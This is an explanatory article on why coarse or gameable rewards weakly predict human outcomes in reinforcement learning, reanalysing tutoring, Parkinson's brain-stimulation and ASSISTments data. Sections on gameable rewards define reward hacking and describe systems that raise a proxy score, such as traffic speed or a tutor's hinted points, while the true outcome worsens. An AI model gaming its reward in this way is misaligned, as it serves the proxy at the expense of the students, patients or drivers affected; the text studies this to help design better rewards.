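# Why coarse rewards can fail to predict human-reported outcomes in learning systems

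## Environmental rewards, human returns and what prediction means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Consider a tutoring program for a college statistics course that earns one point whenever a student answers correctly. The outcome that matters is the exam result, but nobody can hold an exam after every problem, so the points serve as a proxy, a stand-in that is easier or quicker to measure. Training makes the program good at collecting points, but this may not improve students' exam results. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) found only a weak relation between reward and exam performance in a real probability course with such a tutor.

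### From single rewards to a return

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, sets out standard terms that fit the tutor. The *state* is the information the program has when it acts: the problem on the screen, the student's earlier answers and the time spent so far. The *action* is what the program chooses to do, such as letting the student work alone, offering a hint or showing the full solution. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may involve chance, so the tutor might offer a hint in a given state seven times out of ten. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here one student working through one set of problems. At each step the environment, meaning everything outside the program, computes the *environmental reward* by a fixed rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

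The *environmental return* adds up these rewards over the episode, usually with a discount:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an interaction never ends. It also gives early rewards more weight, which encourages the program to reach its goal sooner. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84. If a task has a known length, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the rewards without discounting.

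Discounting can give a tutor a lower return for a student who seems to have learned something than for one who does not. Suppose there are four problems, each right answer earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A student who gets the first two right and the last two wrong brings a return of 1.9, while a student who gets the first two wrong and the last two right brings about 1.54. Without discounting, both returns are 2, so they don't distinguish the two students.

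The *value* of a policy, written $J(\pi)$, is its expected return over the episodes it might produce. In practice, people estimate it by averaging the returns from many episodes.

The *human return* is a score for the whole episode that comes from the people served. Gao and colleagues write this return, too, as a discounted sum of per-step rewards, but nobody observes the individual human rewards, only the total at the end. They also let the human reward vary randomly for the same state and action, because many things besides the program's behaviour affect how a person responds. The sum is a modelling convenience that lets us ask how much each step contributed.

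### Ratings, measured outcomes and expert verdicts

Some human returns are the person's own rating, such as a patient's score for a therapy from 1 to 10. Others are measured with a test or an instrument and don't depend on the person's opinion, such as an improvement in an exam score or how fast a patient can open and close a hand. Others are an expert's judgement, such as a clinician's verdict on how the treatment went.

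The literature often puts all of these under "human feedback". Gao and colleagues use the term for exam gains, patients' ratings, grasp speed and tremor recorded by a wearable sensor. In a trial of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, they combine the last three into one score, half rating and half measurement. They also extend the term to signals from third parties such as clinicians, but leave this case to later work because different sources may contradict one another. An exam gain differs from a self-report, however, because a student can learn a lot from a tutor she would have rated badly. *HOPE* (Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2023), which studies a similar tutor and shares two authors with the first paper, calls the exam gain an "aggregated reward", which avoids confusing it with a self-report.

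The phrase has another use in "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a common way of training chatbots. There, labellers rank outputs, and a model that has learned from the rankings supplies the reward for training. A human return is a direct verdict on what a policy did. It needs no ranking, so it suits cases such as surgery, where patients cannot go through the procedure several times to compare.

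### Coarse, sparse and gameable rewards

People who complain that a reward is uninformative may mean quite different things.

A reward is *coarse* when it has so few possible values that many different episodes score the same. One point per right answer is coarse because a lucky guess and a careful solution both earn 1. This reward is not sparse, since every problem is scored. There is also no obvious way to game it, as long as the problems are fixed and the tutor can only choose how to explain the material beforehand.

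A reward is *sparse* when it is informative only rarely or only at the end. If the tutor received nothing until the exam and then the student's mark out of 100, its reward would be sparse but not coarse. If the purpose of the course is to raise that mark, any behaviour that raises the reward also serves that purpose. Murphy treats sparseness as a difficulty of learning, because even when the reward is correct, the program gets feedback so seldom that it has difficulty learning what earns it. The *HOPE* paper adds a distinction that matters in teaching and medicine. A mouse in a maze gets almost no reward until it reaches the food, whereas a student makes progress all along but nobody sees it until the test. Gao and colleagues argue that an evaluator should try to reconstruct those hidden steps instead of scoring them as zero.

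A reward is *gameable* when behaviour that does not serve its purpose can raise it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The reward is average speed, and its purpose is to shorten the total commute. Average speed varies smoothly and is available at every moment, so it is neither coarse nor sparse. Yet cars trained to maximise it produced longer commutes than cars that followed a model of ordinary human driving.

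Whether a reward is gameable depends on what the program is able to do as well as on the reward. Let the tutor give hints that contain the answer, and the harmless point per right answer becomes gameable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this exact. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the value of a policy under two rewards. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

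$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one reward and lowers the other. In their illustration, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, while a coarse proxy assigns 1 to each room. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), but the kitchen's true value is higher, at 3 compared with 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would be safe. Coarseness can therefore make a reward gameable, but only when the differences it hides are large enough to reverse a choice.

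A proxy reward is unhackable over all policies, including randomised ones, only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both order all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if the two rewards rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. They also prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards exist for any finite set of policies.

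### Pearson and Spearman correlation

A correlation coefficient puts a number on how far two scores move together. Pearson's $r$ works with deviations from the average. For $n$ pairs of scores $(x_i, y_i)$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator is positive when above-average values of $x$ tend to come with above-average values of $y$. Dividing by the spreads keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result equals −1 or 1 only when all the points lie on a straight line.

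Adding a constant to every $x$ leaves $r$ unchanged, since the average shifts by the same amount. In the brain-stimulation trial, Gao and colleagues report negative Pearson coefficients for all four patients, which means that policies with better environmental returns tended to have worse human returns. They attribute the negative coefficients to their reward consisting only of penalties while the human returns are positive. That difference cannot explain the sign, because adding 1,000 to every environmental return would make them all positive without changing $r$.

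Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks. The size of the gaps between scores no longer matters, so any steadily rising relation, straight or curved, gives 1. If no two values tie, the formula shortens to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Tied values each get the average of the places they take up, and then only the longer calculation is correct. With coarse rewards, ties between single episodes are the normal case.

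For one patient in the same trial, the six policies ranked 1 to 6 by environmental return rank 1, 6, 3, 4, 5 and 2 by human return. The squared differences sum to 32, so $\rho = 1 - 192/210$, or 0.086. The coefficient is close to zero even though four of the six policies hold the same place in both rankings, because the second and sixth have swapped places. With so few policies, one such swap can change the coefficient this much.

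### What "the reward predicts the human return" can mean

The claim that the tutor's points predict exam gains can mean three things. It may be about single episodes, where students who collect more points gain more. It may be about the ranking of policies, where a tutor with higher average points always has a higher average gain. Or it may be only about the winner, where the tutor with the most points also has the largest gain. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) similarly distinguishes three things a designer might want a reward to express: an ordering of trajectories (the step-by-step records of episodes), an ordering of policies, or just a set of acceptable policies.

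Nine invented students, three under each of three tutors, are enough to separate episodes from policies.

| Tutor | Points of the three students | Exam gains of the same students | Average points | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 7 |

Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's $\rho$ are both 0 across the nine students, but both are 1 across the three tutors' averages. Under each tutor, students with more points gained less, perhaps because they already knew the material and had less left to learn. Between tutors, better teaching raises both points and gains. These two tendencies cancel across the students, and averaging removes the one within tutors. Points totals would therefore rank the tutors correctly by average gain here, but would not help identify which students had learned.

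The opposite can also happen. A tutor that gives hints freely may raise every student's points above what they would earn with a stricter tutor without increasing their gains, while the stronger students still have more points and larger gains under either tutor.

Choosing one policy to deploy doesn't require ranking all the candidates correctly. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers choosing healthcare policies using recorded data, notes that performance estimates need only correlate well with the true values, not match them. It reports Spearman's $\rho$ for the whole ranking and *regret* for the choice of the best policy. Regret is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy with the highest estimate. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses regret@k, which instead subtracts the highest true value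 among the $k$ policies with the highest estimates, and so suits a team that can try out a shortlist. Both papers compare an estimate with the quantity it estimates, but the same measures can be used when a reward is a proxy for a human return.

A measure can rank policies poorly overall and still pick the best one, and the reverse also happens. For the patient with a $\rho$ of 0.086, the policy with the best environmental return also had the best human return, so the regret was zero. With six policies, however, a random order would put the right one first one time in six, so one correct pick proves little. Gao and colleagues also ran a simulated task in which programs ask questions about a hidden picture, and a score from a separate model replaces the human return. Over eight policies $\rho$ was 0.69, yet the policy with the highest reward came second on the substitute score, with 3.23 against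 3.66, a regret of about 12 per cent of the best score. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when estimating exam gains for four tutoring policies in the *HOPE* experiments. Importance sampling, which reweights old data to judge a new policy, reached a rank correlation of 0.8 but chose a wrong policy, while a variant of their own method reached only 0.4 and chose the best one.

Any such relation holds for the policies on which someone measured it. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward whose Pearson correlation with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a given *base policy* visits. They measure this correlation over single steps rather than whole episodes. In the traffic simulator, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove roughly as people do, but the correlation broke down once training had maximised speed.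 They call it *reward hacking* when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. Similarly, a tutoring program's points might track exam gains while its hints resemble those of ordinary teachers, but stop tracking them once the program has learned which hints earn points.

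## Tutoring and brain stimulation: trials that measured both

Checking whether a reward predicts a human return requires measuring both for the same people. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao and colleagues did this for a statistics tutor and a brain stimulator, and added a simulated task with no human participants. They mainly wanted to estimate the human returns of new policies from data recorded under older ones, and they use the correlations between rewards and human returns mostly to show why this is hard. They explain the low correlations in only a few lines. That explanation is worth testing against the study's own numbers, because anyone who wants to repair such a reward needs to know what is wrong with it.

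### The tutor's points and the exam gains

The tutor ran in an introductory probability and statistics course at North Carolina State University, where 1,288 students volunteered over five academic years. Each student studied a textbook, took an exam, worked through 12 problems with the tutor and then took a second exam. For each problem, the tutor used 140 features of the student's record to choose whether to let the student work alone, offer hints or show the full solution.

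The tutor received a reward of 1 when an automatic grader marked the student's answer at least 80 per cent correct, and 0 when the mark was lower. It also received 0 on every problem where it displayed the solution, even if the student might have solved the problem alone.

The human return is the gain between the two exams, adjusted for the student's starting point:

$$G^{H} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{post}} - \text{score}_{\text{pre}}}{\sqrt{1 - \text{score}_{\text{pre}}}}$$

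Both scores run from 0 to 1. A student who rises from 0.36 to 0.68 has a gain of 0.32/0.8, or 0.4. One who rises from 0.84 to 0.92 has a gain of 0.08/0.4, or 0.2. The second student's score rose a quarter as much, but the gain is half as large because the denominator is smaller for students who had less room to improve. The first exam had 14 problems. The second had 20, of which 14 matched the earlier ones in structure and six were new problems that combined several principles.

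Gao and colleagues report the correlation between the two returns for each year. The last column shows the square of Pearson's $r$, which is the share of the variance in gains that a straight-line prediction from the points would explain.

| Year | Pearson | Spearman | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.130 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.161 | 2.4% |
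| 5 | 0.183 | 0.103 | 3.3% |

Even in the best year, the points explain only about 3 per cent of the variance in gains. The first four years had 1,148 students in total and the fifth had 140. If the first four were of similar size, the differences between the five Pearson coefficients are no larger than chance would produce around a single value of about 0.12. With 1,288 students, a coefficient of that size means the true correlation is almost certainly above zero, so the points do predict gains, but only weakly.

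These correlations are across individual students, pooled over all the policies the tutor followed that year, so they don't show whether a policy with higher average points also produces higher average gains. Four policies ran in the fifth year, but Gao and colleagues do not report how their average points compare with their average gains. Even if they did, a Pearson correlation across only four policies would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

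### What the authors blame

Gao and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the rewards, which are discrete and don't distinguish among the tutor's choices. A student can earn the point by working out the answer alone or by following hints. Displaying the solution always gives a reward of 0, even if the student could have solved the problem.

This explanation combines several problems that need different fixes. The 80 per cent cut-off makes the reward discrete, since answers marked 80 and 100 both earn 1 while an answer marked 79 earns nothing. Using the mark itself as the reward would fix that, but the tutor would still earn 0.95 whether a student reached 95 per cent alone or by following hints. It would also still earn zero for displaying a solution. Grading the reward more finely would not fix these last two problems, because they come from what the reward leaves out or gets wrong.

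The reward treats hints and independent work alike, but it does distinguish both sharply from displayed solutions. A tutor trained only to collect these points would have no reason to display a solution unless doing so helped the student with later problems in the same set.

Gao and colleagues could have tested their explanation with the data they already had. The logs contain the mark for each problem and the number of hints, so one can compute alternative returns for the same episodes and correlate each with the students' gains. If the cut-off lowered the correlation, adding up marks instead of points should raise it. If hints lowered it, counting only answers that students reached alone should raise it. If the zeros for displayed solutions lowered it, dividing the points by the number of problems the student was allowed to attempt should raise it. The paper contains no such comparison,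 so the explanation is plausible but untested, and several other things could produce correlations just as low.

### Other reasons for a weak correlation

The rule about displayed solutions may matter more than the authors suggest, because the tutor decides when to display one, and so the return partly measures the tutor's choices rather than anything the student did. In the *HOPE* paper, Gao and colleagues describe what looks like the same tutor and report that for the first six semesters it followed an "expert" policy that picked its actions at random.

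Suppose the tutor picks each of the three actions with equal probability, and every student would get 90% of problems right if allowed to try. The tutor then shows each student four solutions on average, but some students see two and others six. Without discounting, the variance of the points is $12 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 2.88$. Variation in the number of solutions shown accounts for $0.9^2 \times 12 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2.16$ of this, or three quarters. Equally good students would therefore get quite different totals, mainly because the tutor randomly showed some of them more solutions than others.

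Real students differ in ability, which adds more informative variance, so the true share is probably lower than three quarters. The earlier data may also not be entirely random, since the 2023 study describes them as coming from a mixture of policies. But the problem arises under any policy that shows some students more solutions than others. If students learn from studying a worked solution, showing them one lowers the points and raises the gain, which is worse than just adding noise.

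Prior ability is another possible explanation. A student who already knows some probability will solve more of the 12 problems and earn the tutor more points, but has less left to learn. The gain formula only partly corrects for this. A perfect second exam gives a gain of $\sqrt{1 - \text{score}_{\text{pre}}}$, so a student who starts at 0.36 can gain at most 0.8, while one who starts at 0.84 can gain at most 0.4. In the *HOPE* paper, Gao and colleagues describe the measure as independent of the student's incoming competence, but its maximum depends on the first score. Prior knowledge could therefore raise points and lower gains, hiding a stronger relation between the two among students who started at the same level. Comparing students with similar first scores would reveal this, but the 2023 study reports no such comparison.

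The gains are probably noisy. A gain is the difference between two exam scores, so it contains the luck of both exams, while much of what the student already knew cancels out. The denominator magnifies this error more for students with high first scores. If bad luck lowers a student's second score by 0.1, the gain falls by 0.125 for a student who started at 0.36 and by 0.5 for one who started at 0.96.

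In *HOPE*, Gao and colleagues found an average gain of 0.054 under the expert policy, with a standard error of 0.06, so the uncertainty was as large as the gain. Under the best trained policy, the average gain was 0.167, with a standard error of 0.02. Some of the spread in gains must come from real differences in how much students learned. Separating these from exam luck would require knowing how closely a student's scores agree on two equivalent exams, which neither paper reports.

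Study habits also affect gains in ways mostly unrelated to how the reward is graded. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted the same 1,288 students into four groups based on their first interactions with the tutor. This time they used the exam gain itself as the environmental reward, given once at the end. Two groups had negative average gains under the original policy. One was 101 students who rushed through the questions without seriously tackling any of them. The other was 24 students who overused hints and still made many more mistakes than others.

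The second group fits poorly with the idea that hints produce points without learning. These students took plenty of hints and learned little, but they also got many answers wrong, so the hints can't have earned them many points. If anything, they should strengthen the correlation, because their points and gains are both low. The group is too small to refute the authors' explanation for everyone else, but it is a reason to check how often a hint leads to a point before blaming hints for the weak correlation.

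These rival causes are compatible with each other and with the paper's own explanation. An analysis that controlled for the first exam score and the number of displayed solutions would separate the main ones. Until someone does that analysis, the tutor study gives good evidence that these points poorly predict individual gains, but almost no evidence about why.

### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

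Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses to the basal ganglia, brain structures that help control movement. A pulse generator under the patient's collarbone supplies the current through implanted electrodes, which also pick up the electrical activity of the surrounding tissue. Parkinson's disease can strengthen that activity in the beta band, usually 13 to 35 cycles per second. A controller can therefore use the strength of activity in this band, called *beta power*, as a rough sign of how well the stimulation is working and adjust the current in response.

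Gao and colleagues tested such controllers on four patients in monthly clinical sessions. Every two seconds, the policy receives the beta power from the last ten steps and sets the amplitude of the pulses, $a$, as a fraction of the maximum that clinicians allow. For safety and minimum benefit, $a$ cannot fall below 0.4 for one patient and 0.6 for the other three. The reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 - 0.2a & \text{if beta power is above a threshold} \\ -0.2a & \text{if it is below} \end{cases}$$

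The penalty of 1 discourages the irregular brain activity, and the penalty of $0.2a$ discourages high amplitudes to save the battery. The researchers set each patient's threshold so that a fifth of the readings from early exploration fell below it. The reward comes close to having two values, because crossing the threshold changes it by 1, while going from the lowest to the highest amplitude changes it by at most 0.12 per step. It is technically continuous, since the amplitude can take any value in its range.

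The human return comes at the end of each session, which lasts more than ten minutes and so has at least 300 steps. Half of it is the patient's rating. A quarter is hand speed, which tests for the slowness of movement that the disease causes, and the other quarter is the share of the session spent with tremor. The human return does not include battery life, so its purpose is partly different from the reward's, and a finer-grained reward would not change that.

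Each patient tried six policies. One always used the lowest permitted amplitude, and the other five came from reinforcement learning at different stages of data collection. Clinicians first screened the policies and kept only those that worked at least moderately well. Each policy then ran for more than ten sessions, and the researchers averaged the results. The correlations are therefore across policy averages, not across single episodes as in the tutor study. The last column below shows the correlations recalculated from the published averages, leaving out the policy with the lowest human return for each patient.

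| Patient | Pearson | Spearman | Pearson without the lowest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.396 | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −0.477 | −0.6 | −0.52 |
| 2 | −0.599 | 0.086 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −0.275 | 0.086 | 0.77 |

With six policies, a Pearson correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. None of the four correlations is close to either threshold. Even for patient 2, whose correlation is the most negative, the standard 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.41, which is compatible with a reward that is strongly harmful, useless or mildly helpful.

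### One policy decides the sign

All four Pearson coefficients are negative, and the previous section showed that this is not because the rewards are penalties. The published averages for patient 0 show where the minus sign comes from. The last column gives the product of each policy's differences from the average environmental return and the average human return. These products add up to the numerator of Pearson's formula.

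| Policy | Environmental return | Human return (in the study's units) | Product of the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −64.18 | 182.12 | 818 |
| 1 | −128.96 | 187.36 | −389 |
| 2 | −131.37 | 174.78 | −195 |
| 3 | −134.84 | 182.23 | −402 |
| 4 | −129.82 | 158.04 | 124 |
| 5 | −80.69 | 104.80 | −1,860 |

The average environmental return is −111.64 and the average human return is 164.89. Policy 5's environmental return is 30.95 above average and its human return is 60.09 below average, so it contributes −1,860 to the correlation's numerator of −1,904. Dividing that numerator by the product of the two spreads, 4,813, gives the published correlation of −0.396.

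Without policy 5, the averages become −117.83 and 176.91. The numerator is then 328 and the denominator 1,379, so the correlation is 0.24. Leaving out the lowest policy also makes the correlation positive for patients 2 and 3, but it stays negative for patient 1. The new values are no more trustworthy than the old ones, because they rest on five policies, and for patient 2 the human returns of those five differ by only about 4 per cent.

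For all four patients, the policy with the worst human return has the second-best environmental return, always between −80 and −87. Gao and colleagues do not comment on this pattern or say which policies these are. The policy that always uses the lowest amplitude is a plausible candidate, because it incurs the smallest battery penalty. But over 300 steps without discounting, the battery term can change patient 0's return by at most 36, and the gap between that patient's best and worst environmental returns is 71. Even if that guess is right, saving the battery can be only part of the explanation.

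Despite the negative correlations, the reward would have been a reasonable basis for a first choice of policy. If a clinic had picked the policy with the best environmental return for each patient, the human return would have been 2.8 per cent below the best available for patient 0, 4.6 per cent for patient 1 and 1.2 per cent for patient 2, and it would have matched the best for patient 3. A random pick would have done worse on average for every patient, with expected losses of 6 to 16 per cent.

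However, the runner-up was the least helpful of the six for every patient. Its human return was 22 per cent below the best for patient 1, 44 per cent below for patient 0, and nearly 60 per cent below for the other two. A clinic might have to use it if the first choice caused side effects. Four patients are too few to establish that the top choice is generally safe.

### Does a discrete reward have to fail?

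The result from the simulated task seems to differ from the tutor's. In this task, a language model sees the caption of a hidden picture and asks questions about the picture. The reward is −1 for each turn until the dialogue has revealed most of the picture's key elements, with another −1 when a question gets an uninformative reply such as a plain yes or no. A score from a separate referee model replaces the human return. The referee tries to pick the true picture out of a set using the dialogue, and the score is how far the true picture rises in its ranking between the first turn and the last.

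This reward is at least as discrete as the tutor's points. Yet across eight policies, Gao and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.606 and a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the substitute score. If discreteness were enough to make the two returns unrelated, both correlations should have been much lower.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. With eight policies, a Pearson correlation needs to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so 0.606 might be chance. The correlation also depends heavily on one very poor policy, which scored −18.15 while the other seven scored between −3.20 and 3.66. Without that policy, Pearson's $r$ falls to 0.29 and Spearman's $\rho$ to 0.54.

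The two scores are also not independent. The referee model ends the dialogue once the true picture has risen far enough in its ranking, and the policy loses a point for every turn before that. A policy that raises the true picture quickly therefore tends to do well on both scores. The tutors' scores are not linked this way, because the exam doesn't affect how many points a student can collect. Finally, the dialogue figures compare the averages of policies, in which much of the random variation between episodes cancels out, while the tutor figures compare single students. The difference between 0.6 and 0.1 therefore doesn't show that the dialogue reward is the better measure of an individual episode.

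The dialogue task does illustrate that discreteness alone doesn't make a reward fail, since a discrete reward can follow another score reasonably well when both respond to the same thing. The invented students in the previous section showed that this was possible in principle, since their whole-number points had averages that matched the average gains perfectly.

The brain-stimulation study suggests that coarseness is not necessary for this failure either. Beta power is a continuous signal, and the threshold turns it into something close to a yes-or-no reward. If the threshold were the main problem, beta power itself should follow the patients' outcomes much better. Across all clinical sessions, Gao and colleagues found only low correlations between beta power and the speed of either hand. Its correlations with tremor and with the patients' ratings were low to moderate in three patients and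 strong in one.

The researchers cite earlier clinical studies with similar results and explain that Parkinson's disease causes different symptoms in different people, so the same brain signal may reflect one patient's complaints well and another's poorly. Random variation between sessions probably weakens these correlations too. For the patient with the strong correlations, the threshold may have discarded useful information, and a reward based on beta power itself would be worth trying. Even without a threshold, beta power correlated only weakly with how the other three patients felt, so a finer reward would probably have left most of the mismatch.

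## When one reward value covers different behaviour

A finer reward helps only if the extra grades separate behaviours that differ in value for the people served. Suppose a tutor, much like the statistics tutor, receives a reward of 1 for every right answer, whether the student's success is *unaided* or *assisted* (by hints, a worked answer or an AI tool). Two students each get the first, second and fourth of four problems right, one of them alone and the other after several hints per problem. The tutor receives the rewards 1, 1, 0, 1 for each student. Any calculation that uses only these rewards, whether it adds them up, discounts them or feeds them to a neural network, gives the same result for both students. An analyst needs other information to tell the students apart, such as the number of hints in the logs.

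### A ceiling on the correlation

Write $R$ for the reward and $H$ for the human return, and sort the episodes into groups that share the same reward. $E[H \mid R]$ is the average human return within a group. The variance of the human return then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \mathrm{Var}(E[H \mid R]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(H \mid R)]$$

$\mathrm{Var}(E[H \mid R])$ measures how far apart the group averages are, and $E[\mathrm{Var}(H \mid R)]$ is the average spread within the groups. The cross term is zero because deviations from a group's average themselves average to zero within that group.

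The reward is constant inside each group, so it can only track differences between the group averages. In symbols, $\mathrm{Cov}(R,H) = \mathrm{Cov}(R, E[H \mid R])$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a squared covariance never exceeds the product of the two variances. Dividing both sides by $\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\mathrm{Var}(H)$ gives

$$r^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[H \mid R])}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

Rescoring the reward cannot raise this ceiling, because it is still constant within each group. A reward with only two values always reaches its ceiling, ignoring sign, because a straight line can pass through any two group averages.

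An invented example shows how low the ceiling can be. A tutor gives each student one problem, and one of four things happens.

| What happens | Probability | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Hinted success | 0.35 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Failure | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Solution shown | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |

Students who earn the point gain 0.175 on average, and those who do not gain 0.125. The variance between the two groups is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.05^2 = 0.000525$, while the variance of all the gains is 0.01315. Their ratio is 0.04, and its square root, 0.20, is the correlation between reward and gain. The 0.175 average combines unaided and hinted success, which earn the same point even though unaided success brings six times the gain.

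A longer problem set doesn't by itself make points a better predictor of gain. If each student works through 12 such problems, with independent results and gains that add up, the covariance and both variances grow twelvefold, so the correlation between total points and total gain stays at 0.20.

If the reward distinguishes hinted from unaided success, the only variance left within a group is between failures and displayed solutions. This variance is $0.3 \times 0.075^2$, or about 0.0017, so the maximum correlation rises to $\sqrt{1 - 0.0017/0.01315}$, or about 0.93.

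Whether the reward reaches that ceiling depends on the values the designer assigns to the three groups. The obvious scale, with 1 for unaided success, 0.5 for hinted success and 0 for no success, gives a correlation of only 0.64. Lowering hinted success to 0 raises the correlation to 0.90. Reaching 0.93 also requires scoring no success at 0.3, above hinted success, because half of the students without a success saw a solution and learned from it.

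All these figures assume that students who behave the same way gain the same amount. If gains vary around the averages in the table with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ceiling falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for the original reward and from 0.93 to 0.46 for the one that separates hinted success. So we can't tell from a low correlation alone how much of the problem comes from giving different behaviours the same reward.

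### When merging does no harm

Which behaviours share a reward value matters more than how many values the reward has. Here are the ceilings for four ways of grouping the same behaviours.

| Groups that the reward distinguishes | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|
| Any success; no success | 0.20 |
| Any success; failure; solution shown | 0.41 |
| Unaided success; hinted success; no success | 0.93 |
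| Unaided success; solution shown; hinted success or failure | 1.00 |

Three of these rewards have three values each, but their ceilings range from 0.41 to 1. The reward in the bottom row gives the same value to hinted success and failure. This loses nothing in this example because both bring a gain of 0.05, even though they look like opposites.

Merging is also harmless when the merged behaviours always occur in the same proportions. Suppose several tutors have different success rates, but for each tutor, half of the successes are unaided and half of the other problems end with a displayed solution. A tutor with success rate $p$ then has an average gain of $0.125 + 0.05p$, so ranking these tutors by average points also ranks them correctly by average gain.

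This relation can fail when the policy changes. Suppose a new tutor offers hints more freely, so that the probabilities become 0.25 for unaided success, 0.60 for hinted success, 0.05 for failure and 0.10 for a displayed solution. The success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.85, but the average gain falls from 0.16 to about 0.13.

### Hints and attempts in a mathematics tutor

Much of the evidence on how much a right-or-wrong mark leaves out in practice comes from ASSISTments, a web-based mathematics tutor. Its early problems came from past Massachusetts state exams. A student who gets a problem wrong has to work through a few simpler questions that break it into steps. The student can also ask for hints, the last of which usually gives the answer.

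*Addressing the Testing Challenge with a Web-Based E-Assessment System* (Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, 2006) used the tutor's logs to predict the state exam scores of 417 eighth-grade students. On average, these students had spent 256 minutes with the tutor and finished 140 problems. The share of problems they got right explained 56.6 per cent of the variance in exam scores. A stepwise regression, which adds a measure only if it improves the fit significantly, then added the share of right answers across all questions, including the simpler ones, and the average numbers of attempts, hint requests and seconds per problem. The resulting model explained 65.9 per cent of the variance.

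Unlike the invented example, ASSISTments gives hinted success the same 0 as failure. It marks a problem right only if the student solves it before asking for a hint or reaching the simpler questions, as Feng explains in a dissertation on the system. A 0 can therefore mean anything from one cautious request for a hint to complete confusion. The study is good evidence that a mark can hide useful differences, but it doesn't test what happens when hinted and unaided success both earn 1.

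Right-or-wrong marks alone also predicted exam scores well. Their correlation was 0.75, far above the 0.03 to 0.18 between the statistics tutor's points and exam gains. One likely reason is that the outcome here is an exam score rather than a gain, so students who already know the material do well on both the problems and the exam. Another is that 140 problems give a much steadier average than 12.

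The closest evidence on learning gains comes from a 1980s study by Campione, Brown and Bryant, who gave learners a series of prepared hints and recorded how much help each learner needed. According to Feng and colleagues, this measure had a correlation of 0.60 with learning gains, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary test, so it accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in gains and the test for 20 per cent.

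In *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009) also examined how well the record of help would predict exam scores without the marks on the original problems. Feng's dissertation gives the results for 391 students from 2004–05 and 616 from 2005–06. The errors below are average distances from the actual exam score, which ranges from 0 to 54.

| Model | Information used | Variance explained, 2004–05 | Error, 2004–05 | Variance explained, 2005–06 | Error, 2005–06 |
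|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Right or wrong, adjusted for problem difficulty | 53.7% | 6.40 | 61.5% | 5.77 |
| Help | Lean model plus hint counts | 58.5% | 6.13 | 66.9% | 5.46 |
| Assistance | Simpler questions, hints, attempts, time and amount of work, without the original marks | 67.4% | 5.46 | 66.6% | 5.39 |
| Mixed | Lean model plus these other measures | 70.7% | 5.04 | 72.8% | 4.89 |

The assistance model outperformed the lean model in both years, even though it leaves out whether students solved the original problems. It still has some information about correctness. It includes the share of simpler questions that students got right, and because those questions appear only after an error, the amount of extra work a student did also reflects how often the student went wrong.

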